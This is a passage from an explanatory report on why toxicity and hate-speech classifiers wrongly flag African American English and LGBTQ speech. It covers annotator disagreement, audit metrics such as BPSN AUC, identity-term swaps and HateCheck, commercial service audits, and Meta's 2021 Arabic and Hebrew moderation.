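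It is less clear how much of the effect comes from knowing the dialect. The instructions for the second and third groups also said that certain words, such as the n-word with a final "a" and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE. Workers could also open a list of examples, including "I got my black ass handed to me", which was marked as not toxic. Those workers had different guidelines as well as more information. Some may also have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The wording of the question mattered more than either kind of information. Among workers who saw only the text, asking about "anyone" instead of "you" raised the "yes" rate by almost 16 percentage points.

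### Swear words or grammar?

AAE differs from SAE in both vocabulary and grammar, and a classifier could react to either. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained separate BERT classifiers on the Davidson and Founta datasets. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass". The share of these tweets that the Davidson-trained classifier called offensive or hateful fell from 98.6% to 66.0%. The share that the Founta-trained classifier called abusive or hateful fell from 95.7% to 56.5%.

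Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues searched for tweets with four kinds of AAE grammar, including the habitual "be" in "he be working out". The Davidson-trained classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets with each kind offensive, compared with 28% of all the AAE tweets.

Bose, Pandey and Fund partly replicated the first finding in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. Removing swear words again reduced the flags, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on the replacements used. In the original study, a hand check of 50 reworded tweets found that 22% still contained a swear word or had changed in meaning. The grammar result compares AAE tweets only with other AAE tweets, so it doesn't show how the classifier would treat the same sentence in SAE grammar. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment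 Analysis Methods*, compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube comments and transcribed interviews. Even with controls for grammar, type of vocabulary and meaning, most of the tools scored AAE expressions worse in most settings.

Even if swear words explained most of the gap, annotators could still contribute to it, because people who speak African American English (AAE) and people who don't disagree about whether "ass" is a swear word in a given sentence. Annotators who treat it as rude everywhere teach the classifier to do the same, and the resulting errors fall mostly on people who use the word as ordinary grammar.

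### Which annotators disagree?

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found no detectable difference between Black and white participants in how offensive they found posts in AAE. The study asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in AAE and five with swear words. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including items from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality. The comparison by race is limited because only 13% of the participants were Black and because the researchers deliberately kept swear words and slurs, the words most likely to divide people, out of the AAE posts.

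Raters' beliefs mattered more than their race, especially for anti-Black posts. The higher people scored on the racism scale, the less racist they found those posts (a correlation of −0.57). For AAE posts, higher scores went with slightly higher ratings of racism (a correlation of 0.09). Scores on the scale accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for AAE posts. In this study, racist beliefs explained missed abuse much better than they explained wrongful flags on AAE.

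A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, was more like ordinary labelling work and allowed slurs and swear words in the AAE posts. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did, and were particularly likely to call a post racist if it contained the n-word with a final "a". The annotators' race again made no detectable difference for AAE. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of annotators high on the racism scale (0.29) than with those of annotators low on it (0.17), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot.

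In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw studied how groups rate comments about themselves. Three pools of American raters judged the same 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments collection, with five raters from each pool judging every comment. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither group.

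On average, the pools hardly differed. The odds that a control rater would call a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of an LGBTQ rater and 0.986 times those of an African American rater, and the second figure was not distinguishable from 1. The gap was widest for threats, where the corresponding figures were 0.82 and 0.71. But disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. For about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. With only five raters per pool, some differences this large would arise by chance, although the content of the comments suggests that many are real. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters objected to a comment that described homosexuality as a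 deviation from normal behaviour, and no control rater did.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a BERT classifier on each pool's labels. The table shows each classifier's AUC (1 is a perfect ranking) on three test sets, with Perspective for comparison. HateCheck is a public test suite for hate speech classifiers.

| Classifier | Sentence templates | Civil Comments | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on control raters' labels | 0.973 | 0.903 | 0.746 |
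| Trained on LGBTQ raters' labels | 0.987 | 0.869 | 0.792 |
| Trained on African American raters' labels | 0.972 | 0.914 | 0.709 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.974 | 0.664 |

Perspective, which had far more training data, was best on two of the tests and worst on HateCheck. Among the three new classifiers, the one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was best on the templates and HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments. Labels from one minority group's raters don't necessarily improve how a classifier handles language about another group. The classifier trained on African American raters' labels handled harmless uses of "muslim" better than the control classifier but did worse on "gay" and "queer".

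Goyal and colleagues' study shows that whether raters belong to a group affects how they label comments about it. It doesn't show whether using African American raters would reduce wrongful flags on AAE, because the researchers chose comments by the group mentioned, not by dialect. The direction of the effect also varies between groups. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did.

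### How much disagreement do demographics explain?

Most of the variation in labels probably comes from the text rather than from who labels it. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in a set of sexism labels to differences between the tweets, which leaves 8% for demographics and everything else. In the same data, however, the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white annotator. The two figures are compatible if annotators of different backgrounds agree on most tweets and differ mainly on borderline ones, where a classifier most needs guidance.

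Datasets usually have three to five annotators per item, too few to study well how the annotators' backgrounds affect the labels. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides far more ratings, all of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. In one set, 123 American raters, recruited to balance race and age, each judged all 350 conversations. In the other, raters in India and the United States gave each of 990 conversations at least 60 ratings. The researchers treat disagreement about safety as information rather than noise, so they released every rating with the rater's demographic details instead of one verdict per conversation.

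Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied how much disagreement annotator groups can explain, using both DICES sets, the ratings from Sap and colleagues' 2021 study and one other dataset. For each comment that divided annotators, they looked for any group of three or more that was not itself divided. In the two datasets with about five labels per comment, some comments had no such group, so no demographic category, known or unknown, could fully explain the split among those annotators. This did not happen in DICES, so the small number of labels may be the cause. They estimate that about 20 annotators per item are enough for reliable results.

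They still found that race contributed to disagreement in three of the four datasets, and gender in at least two. Most of the effects were small, with 16 of the 21 statistically significant scores within 0.15 of zero on a scale from −1 to 1. If a team recruits annotators by race and gender alone, much of the disagreement will therefore remain, and some of it may be linked to the beliefs that Sap and colleagues measured.

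### Whose label counts as correct?

A classifier's false positive rate depends on whose labels are treated as correct. Suppose crowdworkers label 60 of 100 tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive and 40 harmless, and a classifier flags all of the 60 and 10 of the 40. AAE speakers consider only 30 of the 60 offensive and otherwise agree with the crowdworkers. The false positive rate is then 25% (10 of 40 harmless tweets) by the crowdworkers' labels and about 57% (40 of 70) by the AAE speakers' labels.

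| | By the crowdworkers' labels | By the AAE speakers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tweets | 40 | 70 |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 10 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 57% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but 30 of its flags change from correct to wrong. For the same reason, the false positive rates that Sap and colleagues measured against crowdworkers' labels could understate the problem. If annotators wrongly labelled an AAE tweet as offensive, a flag on that tweet counts as correct. Missed abuse can also go uncounted. If a classifier doesn't flag the comment about homosexuality, that isn't a mistake under the control pool's labels.

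Some of these disagreements have a right answer. A person who reads "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult has misunderstood it, and AAE speakers are better informed about what it means. Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that a short explanation corrects some of these misreadings. Other disagreements are about values. Two people can understand a joke the same way and still disagree about whether its swear words are acceptable. In the 2021 study, people with more traditional values found swearing more offensive, and explaining the words probably wouldn't change that.

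Where values differ, Goyal and colleagues favour letting the people a comment is about decide, since they are hurt most if it is abusive. This works better for attacks on a group than for language the group uses itself. Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a white user calls a Black user the n-word with a final "a", a question the text alone cannot settle. Groups also disagree internally. Harris and colleagues point out that Black women and Black LGBT people face abuse from both inside and outside the Black community, so a rule that treated all African American English as harmless would leave them less protected.

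Labelling data by majority vote is itself a choice about whose judgement counts, because it usually lets the largest group decide. African Americans make up about 13% of the US population. If a team picks five raters at random from that population, about half of the panels will include no African Americans, and African Americans will be the majority on only about 2% of them. Releasing every rating, as Aroyo and colleagues do, makes such conflicts visible, but a platform must still remove a post or leave it up, so someone has to decide how many objections are enough, and from whom. A company that asks targeted communities to relabel its data still has to make that decision, and so does one that has a language model write the labels, because a model's labels also reflect somebody's judgement of what is offensive.

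## How do auditors measure uneven errors, and where can each method mislead?

Auditors mostly use one of four methods to test whether a classifier treats groups unequally. They measure error rates for each group on a benchmark (a public set of labelled examples), swap one identity term for another in the same sentence, run a suite of short tests that each check one kind of expression, or score posts from real accounts. These methods hold different things constant across groups, so auditors can get different results for the same classifier.

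| Method | What it holds constant | What it cannot show on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates per group | The classifier, its threshold and the labelling rules | Whether a gap comes from the classifier or from one group's examples being harder or worse labelled |
| Identity-term swaps | Every word except the identity term | Errors that don't depend on the term, such as those on dialect or veiled insults |
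| Functional test suites | The kind of expression and usually the sentence template | How often the error occurs on a real platform |
| Scores for real accounts | Only the classifier | Which high scores are mistakes, unless someone labels the posts |

### Gaps in error rates

With labelled examples, an auditor can sort a classifier's decisions about group g into wrongful flags (FP), harmless items it let through (TN), missed abuse (FN) and abuse it caught (TP). The error rates and gaps are then

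FPR(g) = FP / (FP + TN) and FNR(g) = FN / (FN + TP)

FPR gap = FPR(g) − FPR(r) and FNR gap = FNR(g) − FNR(r),

where r is a comparison group or the whole test set. It helps to read the two gaps together. If a group has more wrongful flags and less missed abuse than the comparison group, the classifier probably gives all texts about that group higher scores. If both rates are higher, it is worse at telling the group's harmful texts from its harmless ones.

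Both gaps depend on the threshold, however, and websites that use the same classifier choose different ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore proposed measures that use the scores directly. Three of them are versions of AUC, the probability that a toxic text scores higher than a harmless one. The team, all at Jigsaw, divided a test set into comments that mention a group and the rest, which they called the background. They then compared:

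- toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group (subgroup AUC)
- toxic background comments and harmless comments that mention the group (BPSN AUC, for "background positive, subgroup negative")
- harmless background comments and toxic comments that mention the group (BNSP AUC, for "background negative, subgroup positive")

A low BPSN AUC means that wrongful flags for the group are likely at many thresholds, and a low BNSP AUC means the same for missed abuse. Suppose a classifier gives 12 comments these scores:

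| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Mention the group | 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |

Among the comments that mention the group, every toxic one scores higher than every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1, and an auditor who compared scores only within the group would find nothing wrong. The BNSP AUC is also 1, but the toxic background comment scores higher in only six of the nine BPSN pairs, which gives a BPSN AUC of 0.67. A threshold of 0.55 classifies every background comment correctly but wrongly flags two of the three harmless comments about the group. Raising the threshold to 0.82 corrects those errors but misses all the toxic background comments.

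The other two measures are the negative and positive average equality gaps. The negative gap is the probability that a harmless comment about the group scores higher than a harmless background comment, minus one half. The positive gap is the same calculation for toxic comments. Zero means no overall shift, and 0.5 means that the group's comments always score higher. These gaps can reveal shifts too small to put a harmless comment above a toxic one. In template sentences scored by a later version of Perspective, "black" had a BPSN AUC of 1.0 but a negative gap of 0.32. Harmless sentences with the word scored higher than most other harmless sentences, though still below the toxic ones. This might not matter to a site with a well-chosen threshold, but it would matter to one that uses a very low threshold or sorts comments by score. All five measures can miss a group whose scores are more spread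 out but have the same average.

### Why real comments showed more bias than templates

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective's toxicity model on Dixon's template sentences and on 1.8 million real comments. Raters had marked which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of the real comments. On the templates, the BPSN AUC for "gay" rose from 0.57 in the first version to 0.84 in the later one, and for "homosexual" from 0.43 to 0.91. Scores were lower on the real comments and differed more between groups, although the groups with the worst results were broadly the same.

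Their explanation is that templates are deliberately simple. A sentence such as "I am gay" reveals an error that depends on one word, but real discussions refer to groups in far more ways. For example, raters could mark a comment about "same-sex marriage" as about gay people, but a search for "gay" would miss it.

Some of the difference may also come from the labels. Template sentences are written to be toxic or harmless, but raters disagree about real comments. Wrong labels lower any classifier's AUC. Borkan and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting many ratings per comment, but they state that their measures assume reliable labels. If raters misjudge comments about one group more often than comments about others, the classifier will look biased.

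### Swapping the identity term

A swap test avoids some of the labelling problem because it compares a sentence with a near-copy of itself. The counterfactual token fairness (CTF) score is

CTF = score with the dominant group's term − score with the marginalised group's term.

A negative result means that the marginalised group's term raises the score more. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used 34 pairs of terms to audit five commercial moderation services. They illustrate the method with the sentence "Being … is fun", averaging the scores over all five services:

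| Marginalised term | Score | Dominant term | Score | CTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Jewish | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Muslim | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.06 |

The choice of comparison word can change the conclusion. "Black" and "LGBTQIA+" have the same score, but only "LGBTQIA+" has a negative CTF, because "White" scores higher than "Straight". A positive CTF for "Black" therefore doesn't mean the services handle the word well, since both words in the pair may score too high.

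A swap can also change what a sentence means. One test sentence, a real post from HateXplain, claimed that Jews run the government, and the swapped version made the claim about Christians. Only the original repeats an antisemitic conspiracy theory, so a classifier that scores it higher may be right. Hartmann and colleagues reported results for harmless and hateful sentences separately for this reason, and the method is more convincing on harmless ones.

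The test used 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. LGBTQIA+ terms had negative scores in every sample and for every service. Latinx terms mostly scored lower than their white counterparts. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. Amazon's had the largest negative scores, which were for Muslim and Jewish terms, but these disappeared when the sentences were hateful. A sentence that already scores close to 1 leaves little room for an identity term to raise the score. Averages over a whole group also hide differences between words. For example, the mean was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label.

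### Functional test suites

Swap tests cover only one kind of mistake. In software engineering, a functional test checks whether a program gives the right output for a particular kind of input. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applies functional tests to hate speech detection. Its tests draw on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful remarks in order to criticise them, so *HateCheck* includes tests for this error.

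HateCheck has 29 tests and 3,728 short cases. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, such as threats and slurs. The other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate, such as "I love immigrants", which is paired with "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every case. The team dropped any case where fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, along with other cases from the same templates.

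Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers, one trained on the Davidson dataset and the other on the Founta dataset, and two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. They used Perspective's "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of cases each of the four judged correctly.

| Test | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
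|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 1,165 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Quoting hate to denounce it | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

SiftNinja did well on most harmless cases because it flagged very few cases, hateful or not. It scored 18.5% on reclaimed slurs because it got all 15 cases containing "bitch" right and the other 66 wrong, including every use of "queer" and of the n-word with a final "a". It would have scored higher on a test with more "bitch" cases. A test's overall percentage therefore depends on the mix of words its designers chose.

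The BERT results come closer to showing a cause, because the two models have the same architecture but failed on different things. The most likely reason is their training data. The Davidson-trained model judged 17 of the 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word correctly, and the Founta-trained model judged none of them correctly. On sentences that differ only in the group named, the Davidson-trained model was right on 34.9% of those about women and on 69% to 74% of those about each of the other six groups. The Founta-trained model did worst on sentences about disabled people, judging 37.1% of them correctly.

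A classifier can have the same accuracy for two groups but a different mix of wrongful flags and missed hate for each. Perspective's accuracy of 79.6% to 80.8% across all seven groups therefore doesn't show that it made the same kinds of errors on each. A program that flagged every HateCheck case would be right 68.8% of the time, more often than either BERT model (63.2% and 60.2%).

Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a functional test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. They also left humour and other disputed types of text out of HateCheck because they wanted cases with clear answers. This choice makes its labels unusually reliable but excludes many of the borderline posts on which annotators from different groups disagree.

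A later suite, *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), uses one language model to write cases and a second to check whether each case fits its test. For most reclaimed slurs, for example, the text should imply that it is about the writer or the writer's own group. Machine-written cases are cheaper and can be more varied than templates, but the checking model may err on the same expressions as the classifiers under test, and so reject good cases or keep bad ones.

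### Scores for real accounts

Test designers can only include the kinds of speech they know about, but scoring real accounts can reveal others. For *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens. Many of their accounts scored higher for toxicity than those of white nationalists. When the researchers read the tweets, they found conventionally offensive words that had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech. Linguists had already described "mock impoliteness" among LGBTQ people, who trade playful insults partly to cope with hostility.

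The comparison between drag queens and white nationalists mixes two problems. Perspective's toxicity score measures rudeness, so playful insults can raise the drag queens' scores, and polite wording can lower the white nationalists' scores. A calm argument for racial separation, for example, may be hateful without being rude. The ranking alone doesn't show how much each problem contributes.

An account's average score is also a poor guide to how many of its posts a site would remove. Suppose the site removes posts that score above 0.7. If every post from one account scores 0.40, the site removes none of them. Another account could have a lower average, 0.30, and still lose a fifth of its posts if that fifth scored 0.90 and the rest scored 0.15.

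*Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators* describes a later test of the main toxicity models on 20 examples from the drag-queen paper: 10 harmless posts that Perspective had flagged and 10 examples of politely worded hate that it had missed. The page reports some improvement but still calls the examples challenging. Because the set contains only Perspective's past mistakes, the version that made them would score zero, and almost any change to the model would look like progress, even if it introduced new errors elsewhere. The set is also so small that, even if it were a random sample, 15 correct answers out of 20 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

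USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports similar results for gender. According to the researcher, Dorn, the algorithms gave higher toxicity scores to tweets from gender groups with less representation, and were more likely to wrongly class tweets from non-binary users as toxic. The researchers think this is probably because the algorithms misread language common in queer communities. As with the flag rates for AAE, a higher score alone doesn't prove an error, since one group might swear at people more often.

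### Five commercial services, four datasets

Hartmann and colleagues combined several of these methods. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They saw only the scores the services returned, not the models or their training data. They ran the benchmark and swap tests twice, a few months apart, and the results were consistent.

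Of their four benchmarks, ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences with implicit hate, which insults a group without slurs or threats. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains implicit hate and stereotypes from real posts. Civil Comments has longer comments by real people, and HateXplain has short, explicit posts. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in percent.

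| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 |
| Google | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 |
| OpenAI | uncertain | 9.0 / 53.4 | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 |
| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 |

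The missing entry is probably a misprint in the original. When half the examples are hateful, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the two error rates. The published rates for OpenAI on ToxiGen (5.6% and 33.2%) imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier audit of all the services except Perspective, gives rates of 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't match that accuracy either. A false positive rate of 3.32% and a false negative rate of 56.0% would match almost exactly, so a decimal point may have been misplaced.

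Perspective and Google had almost the same accuracy on ToxiGen (61.6% and 62.7%) but made very different mistakes. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless sentences and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, while Google wrongly flagged 39.1% and missed 35.5%. Perspective ranked the sentences fairly well (AUC 0.829), and a lower threshold would have caught much more hate. Google's scores separated hateful from harmless sentences poorly at any threshold (AUC 0.650).

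Perspective's FPR also varied from 1.2% on ToxiGen to 42.3% on HateXplain. Readers can therefore learn little about a classifier from a single published FPR without a description of the harmless texts used to measure it. Results on Civil Comments may overstate how well some services perform. Jigsaw, which published that dataset, reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. In this audit, Perspective's AUC was 0.972 on Civil Comments but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. Amazon's service did so well on Civil Comments that Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer suspected Amazon had trained it on the same data.

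Google's false positive rate (FPR) on ToxiGen reached 99%, the most extreme result for any individual group, and its overflagging was worst for Jewish and disabled people. The dataset had 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences for the Jewish group, and Google flagged 385 of the 400. At most 200 of the flagged sentences were hateful, so at least 185 were harmless, which gives an FPR of at least 92.5%.

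Hartmann and colleagues compared groups without a threshold by using pinned AUC, an older measure from Dixon's team. It combines examples about a group with an equal number from the whole dataset and computes a single AUC. If both halves are evenly split between hateful and harmless examples, pinned AUC is roughly the average of the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs and the AUC of the general examples. For the 12 invented comments above, it would be about 0.92, which hides most of the problem that the BPSN value of 0.67 reveals. Borkan and colleagues had already warned that different kinds of bias can obscure one another in a single number, and that pinned AUC is unreliable when groups have different shares of toxic examples. Hartmann and colleagues addressed the second weakness in their 2025 audit by balancing the examples within each group.

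### Labels, difficulty and sample size

A benchmark's labels can be wrong, so an apparent classifier error may be a labeling error. Two members of Hartmann and colleagues' team read 928 apparent wrongful flags and 1,086 apparent misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. For Perspective's wrongful flags, 13% of the codes they assigned were "hate", meaning that they thought the service was right, and another 11% were "unsure". For the other services, between 2% and 10% were "hate". They disagreed with the labels more often for ToxiGen, where a machine had produced some of the labels. Their judgments may also be wrong, since they were only two people from one university project and their agreement with each other was only moderate to substantial in a trial on a tenth of the items.

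Auditors can remove many wrong labels by keeping only examples on which all annotators agree, as the audit did for its overall tests on ToxiGen and Civil Comments. But this also removes the hard cases, which makes every service look better. If the tests for individual groups included disputed examples, the filter would account for some of the gap between a group's figure and the overall figure.

Unequal difficulty can create a gap even when every label is right. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of easy harmless sentences and 30% of difficult ones, whichever group they mention. If 10% of the sentences about group A are difficult and 50% of those about group B are, the FPR is 4.8% for A and 16% for B. The benchmark shows a gap of 11 percentage points even though the classifier treats equivalent sentences identically. In the Civil Comments sample, comments about the eight groups averaged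 between 58 and 74 words, compared with 48 for the whole sample, so the texts may also have differed in difficulty. Hartmann and colleagues added swap tests partly to avoid this problem.

A gap caused by difficulty can still matter to users. If people write about group B in ways that are harder to classify, a real platform will also remove B's harmless posts more often. The cause of the gap matters more for choosing a remedy, since deleting a classifier's association with B's name won't fix its errors on sarcasm or quotation.

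Dividing a dataset by group also leaves small samples. The audit had 202 ToxiGen sentences about women, half of them harmless. Five wrongful flags among those 101 harmless sentences would give an FPR of 5%, but the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. An auditor needs nearly 700 harmless examples from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between FPRs of 10% and 15%. The swap tests also had small samples. HateXplain supplied 4,140 sentence pairs with Muslim terms, but 97% were hateful, leaving only about 120 harmless pairs. There were about 11 harmless pairs for Latinx terms and about 17 for disability terms. Hartmann and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about disability because the sample was so small.

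### Which words raised the score?

To find out which words affected the services' scores, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a score among the words in a text. It hides different combinations of words and records how the score changes. Suppose a classifier scores "gay festival" at 0.40, "gay" alone at 0.50, "festival" alone at 0.05 and the text with both words hidden at 0.10. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.40 when "festival" is hidden and by 0.35 when it is visible, so its contribution is the average, 0.375. The same calculation gives −0.075 for "festival". The two contributions add up to 0.30, the difference between the score for the full text and the score with both words hidden.

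Identity terms contributed heavily to wrongful flags. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, the five largest contributors were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed most to the hate it missed, which suggests positive vocabulary can disguise an insult. In the hand-coded sample, neutral mentions of a group made up 15% to 27% of the codes for wrongful flags by four of the services, but only 6% for Perspective. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the codes for misses.

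This part of the audit covered only mistakes because SHAP needs many queries for every sentence, and it still took more than a million queries. Looking only at wrongful flags can exaggerate the role of identity terms. Imagine 1,000 harmless sentences, 900 of which mention a group, and a classifier that flags 10% of them at random. About 90% of its wrongful flags will mention a group, even though mentioning a group has no effect on its decisions. SHAP is better than counting words because it measures their effect on the score, but the auditor still needs to know whether "gay" raises the score as much in sentences that the classifier classifies correctly. The hand coding isn't an independent check, because the coders used the SHAP results to decide which kind of mistake had occurred.

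SHAP also can't show why a word raises the score. If "gay" raises it, the training data may have contained too many attacks on gay people, annotators may have mislabelled harmless posts, or the company may have chosen to be cautious. People inside a company can sometimes find the cause. When Borkan and colleagues compared the two versions of Perspective on short comments, they knew which identity terms had received extra harmless training examples. Results improved for most groups, and those that did not improve, such as Black and Asian people, had received no extra examples. An outsider would have seen the same uneven improvement without knowing why.

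Outside auditors can't always tell why a classifier errs, as Google's results show. Given its very high FPRs, Hartmann and colleagues expected the swap test to show a strong effect for Muslim terms, but it didn't. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" might be responsible, but "Islam" was one of the terms they swapped. Some flags may instead have reflected a sentence's topic. Google's service returns separate scores for 16 categories, including insults, toxicity, religion and belief, health, finance, and firearms and weapons. The auditors picked the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score. If those categories included topics, a harmless sentence about Judaism could count as a flag because it was about religion, and one about disability because it was about health. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would make little difference, since both are religious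 terms. The words that contributed most to Google's wrongful flags included "tax", "weapon" and "mormon", which fits this explanation.

Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer found some evidence against this explanation. Google still tended to overflag when they changed the selection of categories, although they could not rule out a mistake of their own. An auditor could test the explanation by resending the harmless ToxiGen sentences to Google and recording each category's score separately.

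## Why can speakers of one language face both wrongful removals and missed abuse?

A classifier that performs poorly in a language gives harmful and harmless posts similar scores, so no threshold avoids both wrongful flags and missed abuse. People can also have their own posts wrongly removed in one language while abuse about them stays up in another. Both problems appear in the record of Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021.

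### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

That month, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into eleven days of Hamas rocket fire and Israeli airstrikes. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, later asked for an independent study of whether Meta had moderated the two languages without bias. Meta commissioned the study from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) presents the results, which are based on interviews, individual cases and Meta's internal data.

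BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also proactively detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's rules, which reflect American law on terrorist organisations, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. More violations stayed up in Hebrew, mainly because Meta lacked that classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. But Meta also left up Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis and wrongly removed posts from Israeli accounts.

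Palestinians could therefore be harmed in two ways. They faced more wrongful removals when they posted in Arabic and had less protection from hostile Hebrew posts that mentioned them. BSR confirmed that hate speech and incitement against Palestinians and Arab Israelis had appeared on Meta's platforms, but it did not publish counts by language.

BSR also named two possible causes for Meta to investigate. Arabic classifiers may make more errors on Palestinian Arabic, which is less common than some other dialects, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. These causes are connected because classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions, including wrong ones. Hebrew is more standardised, and most of its speakers live in one country, so its reviewers are more likely to understand the words and the context.

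Training data was not the only cause of these problems. In one case that involved no classifier, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, because a contractor's employee had copied terms from an American sanctions list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. Meta's rules also banned praise of Hamas even for its acts as the government of Gaza, so a perfectly accurate classifier would still have removed more Palestinian than Israeli political speech.

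The per-user comparison also doesn't compare false positive rates. If Arabic speakers posted twice as much as Hebrew speakers, they would have twice as many wrongful removals per user at the same false positive rate. BSR had no figures on how often posts in each language broke the rules, and it warned that nobody knew what the correct enforcement rates would have been.

### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 as fully implemented, including four it was already carrying out before the review. One was still in progress, and Meta had stopped work on the other four.

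In November 2024, Meta launched a system that detects which Arabic dialect a post is in and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but has published no error rates from before or after the launch. Better routing should also improve the labels that future classifiers learn from, but it won't correct mistakes already in the training data.

BSR had also asked Meta to continue working on Hebrew classifiers and to consider one for a specific Arabic dialect. Neither recommendation was among the five still in progress in mid-2024, and the final update does not describe the outcome of either.

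One of the recommendations Meta dropped was to develop a way to track how much hateful content attacks each group, for example how much is antisemitic or Islamophobic. Meta cited limited resources and other priorities. Without such a count, the company can't readily tell whether it misses more abuse of one group than of another.

### What the leaked 77% measures
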